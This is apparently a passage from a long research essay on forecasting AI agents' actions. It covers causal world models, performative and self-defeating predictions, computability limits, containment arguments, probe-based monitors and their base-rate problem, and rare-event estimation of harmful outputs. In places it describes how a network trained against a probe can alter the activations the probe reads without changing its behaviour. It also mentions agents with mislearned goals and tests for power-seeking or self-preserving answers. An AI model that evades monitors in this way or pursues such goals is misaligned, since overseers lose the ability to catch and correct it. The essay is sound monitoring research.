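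To test whether the observer can rule out treatment 0, we set d to treatment 1. Treatment 1 worked for types 1 and 4 at blood pressure 1, who make up 40% of all patients. Treatment 0 failed for type 1 at that pressure, who make up 20%. These shares sum to 0.6, which is 0.4 short of 1, and model B is this worst case. The same test for treatment 1 gives a sum of 0.2, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

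No pattern of results could have made this agent predictable, because only 40% of patients had blood pressure 1 in training. Even if treatment 1 had always worked for those patients and treatment 0 never had, the sum would have been 0.8. In this example, an observer can rule out a treatment only if more than half of the patients already have the blood pressure that the drug will produce.

Relaxing the assumptions makes forecasting harder:

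- If the agent's beliefs match the training environment only approximately, the lowest possible gap for treatment 1 drops from −0.4 to about −0.55, for the tolerance that Bellot and colleagues chose.
- If the agent learned a proxy for the intended outcome, and the proxy is favourable in at least 90% of cases where the real outcome is, they put the lower bound at −0.64. With no known link between the two, it falls to −1, which is no information at all.
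- If the observer and the agent know only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, no amount of training data can rule anything out.

Seeing the agent perform competently in several environments improves matters, because its world model then has to fit all of them.

These are limits on what an observer can prove. The theorem allows every world model that fits the data, including very strange ones, but training may make some of them much more likely than others. A forecaster who accepts a probability instead of a guarantee could do better by learning which models training tends to produce, as Li and colleagues did when they forecast a network's rule from its depth and weight decay.

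### What reading the world model would add

Under these assumptions, an observer who knew whether the medical agent held model A or model B could forecast its choice with certainty. So in this case the agent's internals can supply information that no amount of observation in training could. The observer needs to know only what the world model implies for patients whose blood pressure the drug has raised.

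As with the bracket models, it would often be easier to run a copy of the agent on the new case and see what it does. That wouldn't work if nobody could stage the situation convincingly.

The forecaster also has to know the agent's goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that Bellot and colleagues' results mostly treat the utility as given, but training may leave an agent with a different utility. An agent that holds model A but prefers whichever treatment is cheaper might still choose treatment 0.

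### Recovering a world model from a policy

Reading a world model out of an agent assumes that it has one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have one if it is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals. In the paper, a world model is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

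The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities can't change over time. The agent receives a goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. It must also be competent, which means that for every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Given all this, anyone who has the policy can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

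√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that achieves at least half of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the error for a transition with probability 0.5 is at most 0.1. The bound is less useful for rare transitions. At a probability of 0.01, the error could be about 0.02, twice the probability, so even a competent agent may have learned little about them.

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose someone wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The agent has to press it ten times, and it succeeds if either of two things happens:

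- the door opens at most r times
- the door opens more than r times

The agent must bet at the start on either more than r openings or r or fewer, and its action reveals which bet it chose. For r = 0, a good agent bets on more than r openings. As r increases, it eventually switches to the other bet, near the number of openings it should expect. If it switches at r = 3 with 10 presses, the probability that a press produces an opening is about 0.3. More presses make the estimate more precise.

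Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence condition, but the average error was low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, whose policies may contain no information about the transition probabilities.

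The procedure uses the agent's policy, not its activations, so it works even when the weights are private, provided someone can run the agent on many goals. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan, as DRC appears to do in Sokoban. The procedure also recovers how the environment works, which may differ from what the agent believes. To recover the agent's own beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume that it acts nearly optimally according to its own world model, instead of assuming that it performs well in reality. A probe might also find knowledge that the procedure misses, for example in an agent that understands its environment but plans badly.

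This result is consistent with the medical example, where behaviour couldn't reveal the agent's world model, because the two concern different kinds of world model. The procedure recovers the probability of each result after each action, and models A and B give the same probabilities for all of those. Their predictions differ only for cases where something other than the treatment fixes the patient's blood pressure. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be optimal for every goal in its environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, though it would need causal knowledge to cope with changes to the environment. Even an observer who recovered the medical agent's transition probabilities perfectly would not know which treatment it would choose after the second drug. To find out, they would have to see how the agent, or a copy of it, responds when something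 fixes blood pressure, or find the difference in its activations.

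## When the agent learns of the forecast or others act on it

The forecasts discussed so far were known only to the people who made them. Suppose a researcher instead adds the forecast "it will call the tool" to the assistant's prompt. The assistant's input now differs from the one the forecast was based on, so it may act differently. Whether a forecast stays correct after the agent sees it depends on how the agent responds, and for some agents, any forecast they see will turn out wrong.

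### An agent that does the opposite

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a green light and a red one. When someone enters a forecast of which light will flash, the box flashes the other one. Anyone who can program could build such a box, and it can be fully deterministic.

Any forecast entered into this box will be wrong, but an onlooker can easily forecast what the box will do. If the onlooker sees someone enter "green", they can write "red" on a slip of paper and be right every time, as long as nobody enters that forecast too. Both people know exactly how the box works, so the first person fails only because their forecast is entered into it.

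Running the exact copy in another room doesn't help either. Suppose the program in room A always defies forecasts, and the engineer has to give it hers at 12:59. At noon she wants to run the copy in room B, but the copy needs the same input as the original, including the forecast she hasn't made yet. If she enters "call", the copy doesn't call the tool, so she changes her forecast to "no call" and runs it again, and this time the copy calls the tool. A faster computer wouldn't solve this, because she would still have to change her forecast after each run. As Ismael explains, every route from the earlier facts to the action passes through the forecast, so the forecaster would first have to forecast her own forecast.

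Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, gives a human version. A machine forecasts what people will do with 99% accuracy, including Bob, a rebel, as long as he doesn't see its output. If Bob learns that someone gives him a probability of 50% or more of doing something, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. The researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do after seeing its answer. Askell shows that three assumptions can't all be true:

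- Prediction: some process f accurately forecasts the outcome of every process.
- Rebellion: some process g, given a forecast of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: someone can run g with f's forecast as its input.

Giving up co-implementation would mean that the machine breaks down or prints nonsense whenever anyone tries the experiment, and there is no independent reason to expect that. Giving up rebellion would mean that Bob can't defy a forecast he has just read, which is hard to believe because even a box with two lights can do it. Askell therefore gives up prediction, concluding that a free agent can't always be forecast, even with full information about the agent and its situation and no randomness in how it decides. The argument has the same structure as the halting problem, a limit on what programs can work out about each other.

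The philosopher James Joyce objected to a similar argument. He said that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and that an act's probability does not affect its calculated value in either causal or evidential decision theory. Askell replies that if Bob enjoys defying forecasts, the forecast affects how much he will enjoy each option, so he has good reason to consider it. This seems right, because a forecast the agent knows about is part of the agent's situation.

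The problem arises because the forecast influences the action, so deliberation matters less than the title of Askell's essay suggests. The box with two lights has the problem without deliberating, and a person who deliberates carefully but ignores forecasts is no harder to forecast after hearing one. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) argues that the puzzle shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction.

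In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed that an intelligence that knew the position and motion of every particle could predict everything, which seems to conflict with the possibility of the box. Ismael answers that the state of the whole universe may settle what happens next, but no forecaster inside it can know all of that state. However many past events the forecaster knows about, something else might still interfere. Syrakos, by contrast, denies that the puzzle has any implications for determinism. For a program on a sealed computer, the dispute matters little in practice, because the engineer may know everything relevant except her own forecast.

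In Michael Scriven's 1965 version of the puzzle, the agent has the same information as the forecaster, works out the forecast without being told it, and does the opposite. Keeping the forecast secret therefore isn't enough if the agent can do the forecaster's calculation itself. Whether it can defy the forecast then depends partly on whether it can finish the calculation before it has to act.

### Publishing a probability that comes true

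Economists faced this problem long before anyone could read a network's activations. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast changes the economy it describes. A forecaster can try to allow for the public's reaction, but people then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on forever. Grunberg and Modigliani say in *Reflexive Prediction* that this regress originally led people to think correct public forecasts might be impossible.

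Two papers from 1954 showed that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it, despite the regress of adjusting the forecast for each new reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* considered price forecasts. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which can make voters join the leading side or rally to the trailing one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives a short version of the proof.

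Let p be the published probability of an action, and let R(p) be the actual probability once the agent has seen p. The published value is correct if

R(p) = p

Suppose that R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, so the difference R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. Because the difference is also continuous, it must equal 0 for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. At that p, R(p) = p, so the published value is correct.

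For example, suppose the assistant calls its tool with probability 0.8 − 0.5p when it sees a forecast of p. If the researcher publishes 0.8, the actual probability is 0.4. If she then changes the forecast to 0.4, the probability becomes 0.6, and publishing 0.6 makes it 0.5. She can instead solve p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives about 0.53, the forecast that stays correct when the assistant sees it.

The proof fails for an agent that acts only when p is below 0.5. The agent is certain to act if the researcher publishes 0.49 and certain not to if she publishes 0.5. R jumps from 1 to 0 without equalling p, so no published value is correct. Her smallest possible error is 0.5, which she gets by publishing 0.5.

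This is a serious limitation for forecasts about a single agent. A deterministic agent either acts or doesn't, so R(p) is always 0 or 1, and it can be continuous only if the agent ignores the forecast. The theorem is more useful for agents that choose partly at random, as language models normally do, and for forecasts about groups. Suppose everyone in a large crowd is as contrary as Bob, but their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a forecaster publishes p, the people with thresholds above p will act, and they are a share 1 − p of the crowd. A published forecast that half the crowd will act is therefore correct, even though no forecast of one member's action could be correct if that member were told it.

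A correct value may also be hard to find. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how much people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

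Forecasters can partly get around the jump by choosing the published value at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that however abruptly outcomes respond to the published forecast, a randomised forecaster can pass a wide range of calibration tests, which check whether forecasts match how often things happen. For the agent that acts only when the forecast is below 0.5, the forecaster could toss a coin each time and publish either 0.499 or 0.501. The agent acts only after the lower number, so it acts about half the time, which matches forecasts of about 50%.

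This works only for tests that treat 0.499 and 0.501 as almost the same forecast. It also doesn't help anyone predict what the agent will do on a given occasion, because the forecast is about 50% every time. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can pass such tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. But an onlooker who knew the agent's rule and saw the published number could forecast every action correctly.

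### Forecasts that change the data they are judged on

A forecast can change an outcome even if the person it concerns never sees it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They call such forecasts performative because they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict.

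Their framework describes a forecasting model by its parameters θ, such as the weights of a probe. D(θ) is the distribution of cases people see while that model is in use. Unlike in ordinary machine learning, this distribution depends on θ, so a model fitted to last year's borrowers may be wrong about the borrowers its own interest rates produce.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that arise from using it:

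θ_stable = the θ that minimises E[loss(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ_stable)

E is the average, and z is a case with its outcome. If the bank deployed a stable model, collected new data and retrained, it would get the same model back. For our assistant, whose only feature is the published probability, the stable forecast under squared error is 0.53.

Repeated retraining can find a stable model by itself, but only if the data don't respond too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues use three numbers to state the condition:

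- ε limits how far the distribution of the data can move when the parameters change by one unit.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. It must be greater than zero, a property known as strong convexity.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ.

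For the squared error (y − p)², both γ and β equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1. With the response 0.8 − 0.5p, ε is 0.5. Starting from 0.8, the forecasts go to 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, each half as far from about 0.53 as the one before. With the contrary crowd, whose response is 1 − p, ε is 1. A forecaster who starts at 0.8 will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 and never settle, although 0.5 would be stable. For the agent with a single threshold at 0.5, no value of ε is large enough, because the agent's response jumps at the threshold. Perdomo and colleagues use this case to show that a stable model may not exist. Retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0.

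They also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. Probes on activations may not meet these assumptions, because the cross-entropy loss used to fit them is convex but not necessarily strongly convex. Adding a penalty on large weights makes the loss strongly convex, though the other assumptions must still hold. The theorem fits neural networks less well, since their loss usually isn't convex in their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights.

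A stable forecast can also be a poor one. Suppose that the assistant tends to go along with forecasts, and calls the tool with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining converges to 0.5, which is correct. But it has a larger average squared error than a forecaster would get by always publishing 0 or 1:

| Published probability | Actual probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
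| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The correct forecast is the worst possible forecast on this measure, because it leaves the assistant as unpredictable as possible. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar example, in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between reducing a forecaster's error by learning, which means fitting current conditions better, and by steering, which means changing the data so that they are easier to predict. Publishing a forecast of 0 or 1 here is steering, although nobody touches the assistant's activations.

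If the agent always does what it hears it will do, a forecast of either "yes" or "no" would come true, so the forecaster decides what happens by choosing one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes how this could happen with a model that forecasts share prices. If the model forecasts a fall and investors sell in response, the price falls, even though a forecast of a stable price might also have come true.

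*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) suggests that forecasters could avoid optimising for which outcome their forecast brings about. They would improve the forecast while holding the outcome's probabilities fixed, then update those probabilities to reflect the new forecast, and repeat. This leads to an honest forecast, but which one depends on arbitrary details such as the starting point. The forecast still helps determine the outcome, even though the forecaster isn't trying to bring about a particular one.

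### People who think an AI has predicted them

An agent may change its behaviour just because it knows a forecast exists. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with 1,305 people in four online studies, mostly using a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem. Box A always held $1, and Box B held $3 or nothing, depending on what an AI system had supposedly predicted. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the system was supposed to be.

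In the first study, 41% of people in the AI condition took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had supposedly filled it. In the second, 45% did so with an AI and 15.3% with a random generator. Talking to a chatbot that claimed to be profiling them made no clear difference. When both studies were pooled, the AI condition multiplied the odds of taking only Box B (the share who did divided by the share who didn't) by 3.39.

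Naito and Shirado say that the more than 40% of people who gave up the certain dollar treated the AI as a predictive authority. That is probably an overestimate, because a fair number of people also gave up the dollar when only chance was involved. The AI label accounts for 15 to 30 percentage points of the 40%.

By giving up Box A, these people got $3 instead of $4 if the system always predicted one box, and nothing instead of $1 if it always predicted two. Averaged over all participants, this reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on what the system predicted.

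The researchers think that the AI made people more likely to treat their own choice as evidence about the contents of Box B. This may be part of the explanation, but the participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy don't fully fit it. On average, they guessed that the AI would match their choice about 62% of the time. If a predictor is right with probability a, people who take one box average 3a dollars, and people who take both average 4 − 3a. Taking one box has the higher average only if a is above two-thirds. At 62%, taking one box averages $1.86 and taking both averages $2.14. The two groups gave similar estimates, so belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't explain why some people took one box and others took both.

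Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by an AI. Across three imagined situations, 36.6% of choices followed the one-box pattern when the predictor was a human expert, 26.7% when it was an AI, and 10.6% when there was no predictor. In one situation, following the pattern meant declining a second job interview because the first company had supposedly predicted whether the applicant would go.

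In the last study, people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. The system always made the same prediction for a given person, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise came mainly from people for whom the system always predicted two boxes. They found Box B empty every time, so many of them probably started taking Box A just because it had money in it. More surprisingly, 30.6% still took only Box B in the final round.

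These studies measure what people believe about AI forecasts and how those beliefs affect their choices. The "AI" didn't predict anything, and no learned agent took part as a player. A language model might make similar choices because it learned from human writing, or different ones because its training rewarded maximising payoffs. Researchers would have to test this by comparing the model's choices with and without any mention of a predictor.

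### Three routes from a forecast to a constraint

A forecast can lead to a constraint on an agent if someone tells the agent about it, changes the agent's situation because of it, or uses it to select or train the agent. An operator can do any of these without the others, and each affects how well the forecast works afterwards differently.

Telling the agent the forecast leaves all its options open. The effect depends entirely on how the agent responds, so one assistant may treat the forecast as an instruction while another defies it. To find the effect, an operator has to measure R(p) by running copies with different forecasts in the prompt. If the operator wants to know how the agent behaves when it is unaware of any forecast, the prompt shouldn't mention the monitoring.

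Changing the agent's situation affects its behavior even if the agent never learns why the change was made. The bank's interest rate affects a borrower who has never heard of its default model, and an operator who removes a tool when a probe forecasts its misuse prevents that misuse even if the assistant doesn't know the reason. Acting on the forecasts also makes them harder to check. If the operator blocks every forecast tool call, correct warnings and false alarms look the same in the log, because no call follows either. To tell them apart, the operator can let a random sample of flagged cases continue, or continue them on a copy of the agent in a simulated environment if a real call could do harm.

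Developers can use forecasts to select outputs or agents without informing the agent or changing what it is allowed to do. Kortukov and colleagues' program selected outputs this way, choosing each sentence by a probe's score. A developer could also train ten versions of an assistant and deploy the one with the lowest forecast rate of misuse. That version is unaltered, but the forecast has determined which policy users will meet. As with the sentences, the version may have been chosen because of a forecasting error, so its real rate of misuse is likely to be higher than forecast.

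Training on a forecast changes the policy. Perdomo and colleagues simulate a similar effect with loan applicants, who adjust features such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score from the bank's model, while their chance of default stays the same. Training a network against a probe can make the probe less reliable, because the network may learn to change the activations that the probe reads without changing the behaviour those activations previously predicted.

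Forecasts can accidentally influence how a later agent is trained. Suppose a team logs its probe's forecasts beside the assistant's transcripts, and a later team trains the next version on transcripts that the probe rated as safe. The forecasts never reached the first assistant or affected what it did, but they helped shape the next version. The later team would need to retest the probe on that version before relying on its forecasts.

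## Limits set by computation, chance and rare events

Even a forecast that nobody discloses or acts on can be hard to get right. The best-known limits come from the theory of computation, which shows that no general method can answer certain questions about all programs. In practice, chance, long tasks and rare behaviour limit forecasts of a real agent much more than these results do.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

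The halting problem is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general method can do this for every program and input. To see why, suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a second program that gives H its own code and does the opposite of what H forecasts. H would be wrong about that program, just as any forecast entered into the box with two lights is wrong.

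Rice's theorem extends this to other behaviour. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, such as accepting exactly one password, then no method that always finishes can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem covers only what a program does, so counting its lines of code is still easy.

These theorems rule out a single method that always finishes and is right about every program, but they allow one that is right about many programs and returns "don't know" for the rest.

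They also don't prevent anyone from forecasting a fixed network by running it. One pass through the network is a fixed list of additions and multiplications, so it always finishes. If a language model has to stop after 10,000 tokens, running a copy with the same random seed will show whether it calls a tool on a given request.

If requests have a maximum length, a program that tries every possible request will eventually determine whether any of them would lead to a tool call. The halting problem therefore doesn't prevent an answer, but the amount of computation does, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 possible requests of 1,000 tokens.

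An agent that can run code and store files without limit could carry out any program, so no general method can work out everything it would do if it ran forever. But operators usually want to know what it will do within a set time, such as whether it will delete a file in the next hour.

### Is advanced AI unpredictable in principle?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They argue that it is impossible in principle to contain a machine far more intelligent than people, meaning to control it with a method that stops it whenever it would harm humans and lets it run otherwise.

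Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no checker can always tell whether a program will do harm. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T stops, so a checker that always worked would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To apply this result to a superintelligent machine, they assume that the machine can run any program and that its input can be as complicated as the state of the world.

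The proof is valid, but it shows less than the title claims. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary laptop can also run any program, so the same proof applies to laptops. It rules out a perfect checker for everything a person might run on a laptop, without showing that a laptop running a calculator is unpredictable. Similarly, forecasting one agent with known weights doesn't require a method that works for all possible agents.

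The operator can also accept mistakes in one direction, by using a control method that runs only the programs it can show to be harmless. Such a method would block some harmless programs, which might be acceptable even though it doesn't meet the paper's definition of containment.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply to a version of this argument. Formal verification, which proves that a program behaves as intended, works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligent machine would be useless under such restrictions. They are right that nobody can currently prove that a large network acting in the world is harmless, and it would be hard to define "harmless" precisely enough to try. But both problems would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

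Their discussion of "busy beavers" shows both how hard it can be to forecast what a program will do and why a general impossibility proof doesn't settle particular cases. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among very simple programs of a given size. When the paper appeared, nobody had determined whether about 40 candidates with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that none of them does. But one known program with six states writes more than 10^18,267 symbols before stopping, so nobody could forecast its output by running it.

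### Running the agent or finding a shortcut

Running a copy of the agent takes about as much computation as running the agent, so the copy can forecast the agent's actions only if it starts earlier or runs on faster hardware. A shortcut gets the answer with less computation. For example, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be calculated as 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 instead of adding them one at a time. A probe that forecasts a tool call before the model has written its reasoning is an approximate shortcut.

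Some forecasting questions may have no shortcut. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. No known method of forecasting its output for a given input is much better than computing the hash, and finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible. But the probability that a random input produces that output is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2^256, because the hash behaves like a random string.

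Knowing how a system works can make the probability of a rare event much easier to estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results to get 10^−18. Estimating it by watching only for the catastrophe would take about 10^18 samples.

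That estimate assumes the conditions are independent. If the second and third always accompany the first, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

### Long tasks

A forecast of a long task also needs a forecast of the environment. If an assistant is booking a flight, its next action depends on what the airline's website has just shown it. Write P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) for the probability that action a₁ in situation s₁ leads to situation s₂. The probability of a particular course of events is then

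π(s₁, a₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(s₂, a₂) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

The agent's weights determine the π terms. The P terms depend on ticket prices, other customers and whether the user answers a question, so even a perfect reading of the agent's internals wouldn't supply them. At most it would reveal what the agent expects, which could be wrong.

Small errors also accumulate. If a forecaster is right about each step 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all fifty steps is

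0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

or 8%. To be right about all fifty steps 90% of the time, the forecaster would need an accuracy of about 99.8% per step. Chung and colleagues' forecaster got all of MuZero's next five actions right 87% of the time. Ten such stretches in a row, if independent, would all be right only 25% of the time.

Errors often aren't independent. Suppose a forecaster gets every step right in nine runs out of ten and half the steps right in the tenth. Its accuracy per step is still 95%, but it forecasts 90% of runs perfectly. One error can also make later errors more likely. If the forecaster wrongly expects the assistant to choose a morning flight, everything it forecasts about that booking may be wrong.

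Updating the forecast after every real step avoids the accumulation but gives much less warning. As with the grandmaster's win, the result is often easier to forecast than the steps. For example, the assistant may book the cheapest flight whichever website it checks first.

### What chance leaves open

When an agent chooses partly at random, even a perfect probe can give only the probability of each action, unless the forecaster has the random numbers in advance. If a request leads to a tool call in 60% of runs, yes-or-no forecasts of whether the agent will make the call will be wrong at least 40% of the time.

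Chance matters much less for totals than for single runs. In 10,000 independent runs of that request, the number of tool calls will be between about 5,900 and 6,100 with 95% probability. An operator who knows the probability of a tool call accurately can therefore forecast the total well. For rare behaviour, the difficulty is estimating that probability.

### What a clean test can't rule out

Suppose the assistant passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.0003. The tests therefore can't rule out failure rates below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

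As a rule of thumb, if a behaviour never appears in n tests, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million tests without an occurrence. Even that may not be enough for a popular system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day.

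The bound also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. A failure that almost never occurs on ordinary requests may be common on requests from someone trying to cause it.

### Why most alarms for a rare behaviour are false

An operator could instead use a probe to warn of each failure before it happens. Suppose the probe flags 95% of the cases in which the behaviour is coming and only 5% of the others, and that the behaviour occurs once in a thousand cases. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

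| | Behaviour occurs | Behaviour doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are correct. False alarms outnumber true ones because ordinary cases are so much more common, which is known as the base-rate problem.

A high AUROC doesn't prevent this, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, these error rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.99, higher than many of the results for tool calls. For half of the alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

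The probe could still be useful. It narrows 100,000 cases down to about 5,000 that contain nearly all the failures, and a slower, more accurate check could examine those. But an operator who shut the agent down at every alarm would be wrong about 98% of the time.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Tests that find no failures can reveal more if someone measures how close each one came to a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the probability that a given query produces the behaviour being tested for. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of about 0.001, though a single test would probably end in a refusal.

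Estimating the probability of any harmful answer by sampling takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. A single pass through the model gives the probability of each token in that answer, and multiplying these gives the answer's exact probability, even when it is very small. However, this method misses other wordings that would be just as harmful.

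They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries. For each probability p, they calculate the score

−log(−log p)

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such high scores are. Extending the line gives the forecast. In effect, they assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

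For example, suppose the highest probability is typically 10^−4 among 100 queries and 10^−3 among 1,000. This tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 0.75, from −4 to −3. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.69, or about 2%, for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the risk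 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

They also forecast whether different system prompts would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no prompt in the small test had made such an answer more likely than not, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average, a modest improvement over the simpler method's 0.18.

The method assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues also checked it only up to about a thousand times the number of test queries, whereas a popular model may receive billions. The method uses output probabilities rather than activations.

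### Whether internals have beaten sampling

Methods that use internals have clearly beaten plain sampling at estimating rare outputs in very small language models and in wide, untrained networks. The evidence is much weaker for the behaviour of larger language models.

In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two or four layers on inputs of random tokens. They tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next word, for true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true rates by running about four billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would almost always find no cases.

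One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare event more likely and then corrects for this. If an event occurs once in a million inputs, and the new sampling makes each relevant input 10,000 times as likely, the event will occur once in a hundred. Counting each occurrence as 1/10,000 of a case gives the right rate. The researchers chose the inputs using the network's gradients, which show how changing an input token would affect the output.

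Another approach used only activations from ordinary runs. It split each final-layer activation into two uncorrelated parts, and combined the first part from one run with the second part from another. This turns 65,000 activations into about four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial activations that would produce the target token. It is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may still be dependent.

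Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But it often produced estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted these with a correction fitted to the true rates, which nobody would have in a real application.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without this correction. Their own method works in activation space and reaches a rare event in stages. If a tenth of activations pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on, the sixth threshold corresponds to one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate, a bias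 that someone guarding against a catastrophe might prefer.

These experiments concern a single next token, but a few methods now address whole responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering copies of a model towards harmful answers, sampling from those copies, and reweighting the results to estimate how often the original would give such answers. Parulekar and Liu say this method needs substantially fewer samples than plain sampling.

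Liu and colleagues let the model write normally, without steering it. At intervals they pause a batch of partial responses, group those with similar activations, and give each group about the same number of continuations, so they copy a rare kind of opening several times. If one opening represents 1% of the probability and they make ten copies, each copy counts for 0.1%, which keeps the final estimate unbiased. Later in the response, they group by the score of a classifier that detects the behaviour.

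They tested this on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 runs. They estimated that three versions that started with activations were between 1.0 and 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling, while a version that used only the classifier was 0.38 times as efficient. This suggests that early activations carried information about the ending that the classifier couldn't extract from the text so far. The classifier is a weak baseline, though, because it was built to recognise toxic text, and a model trained to forecast endings from the text might have done better. The estimates also varied widely between runs and cover only selected settings on one prompt.

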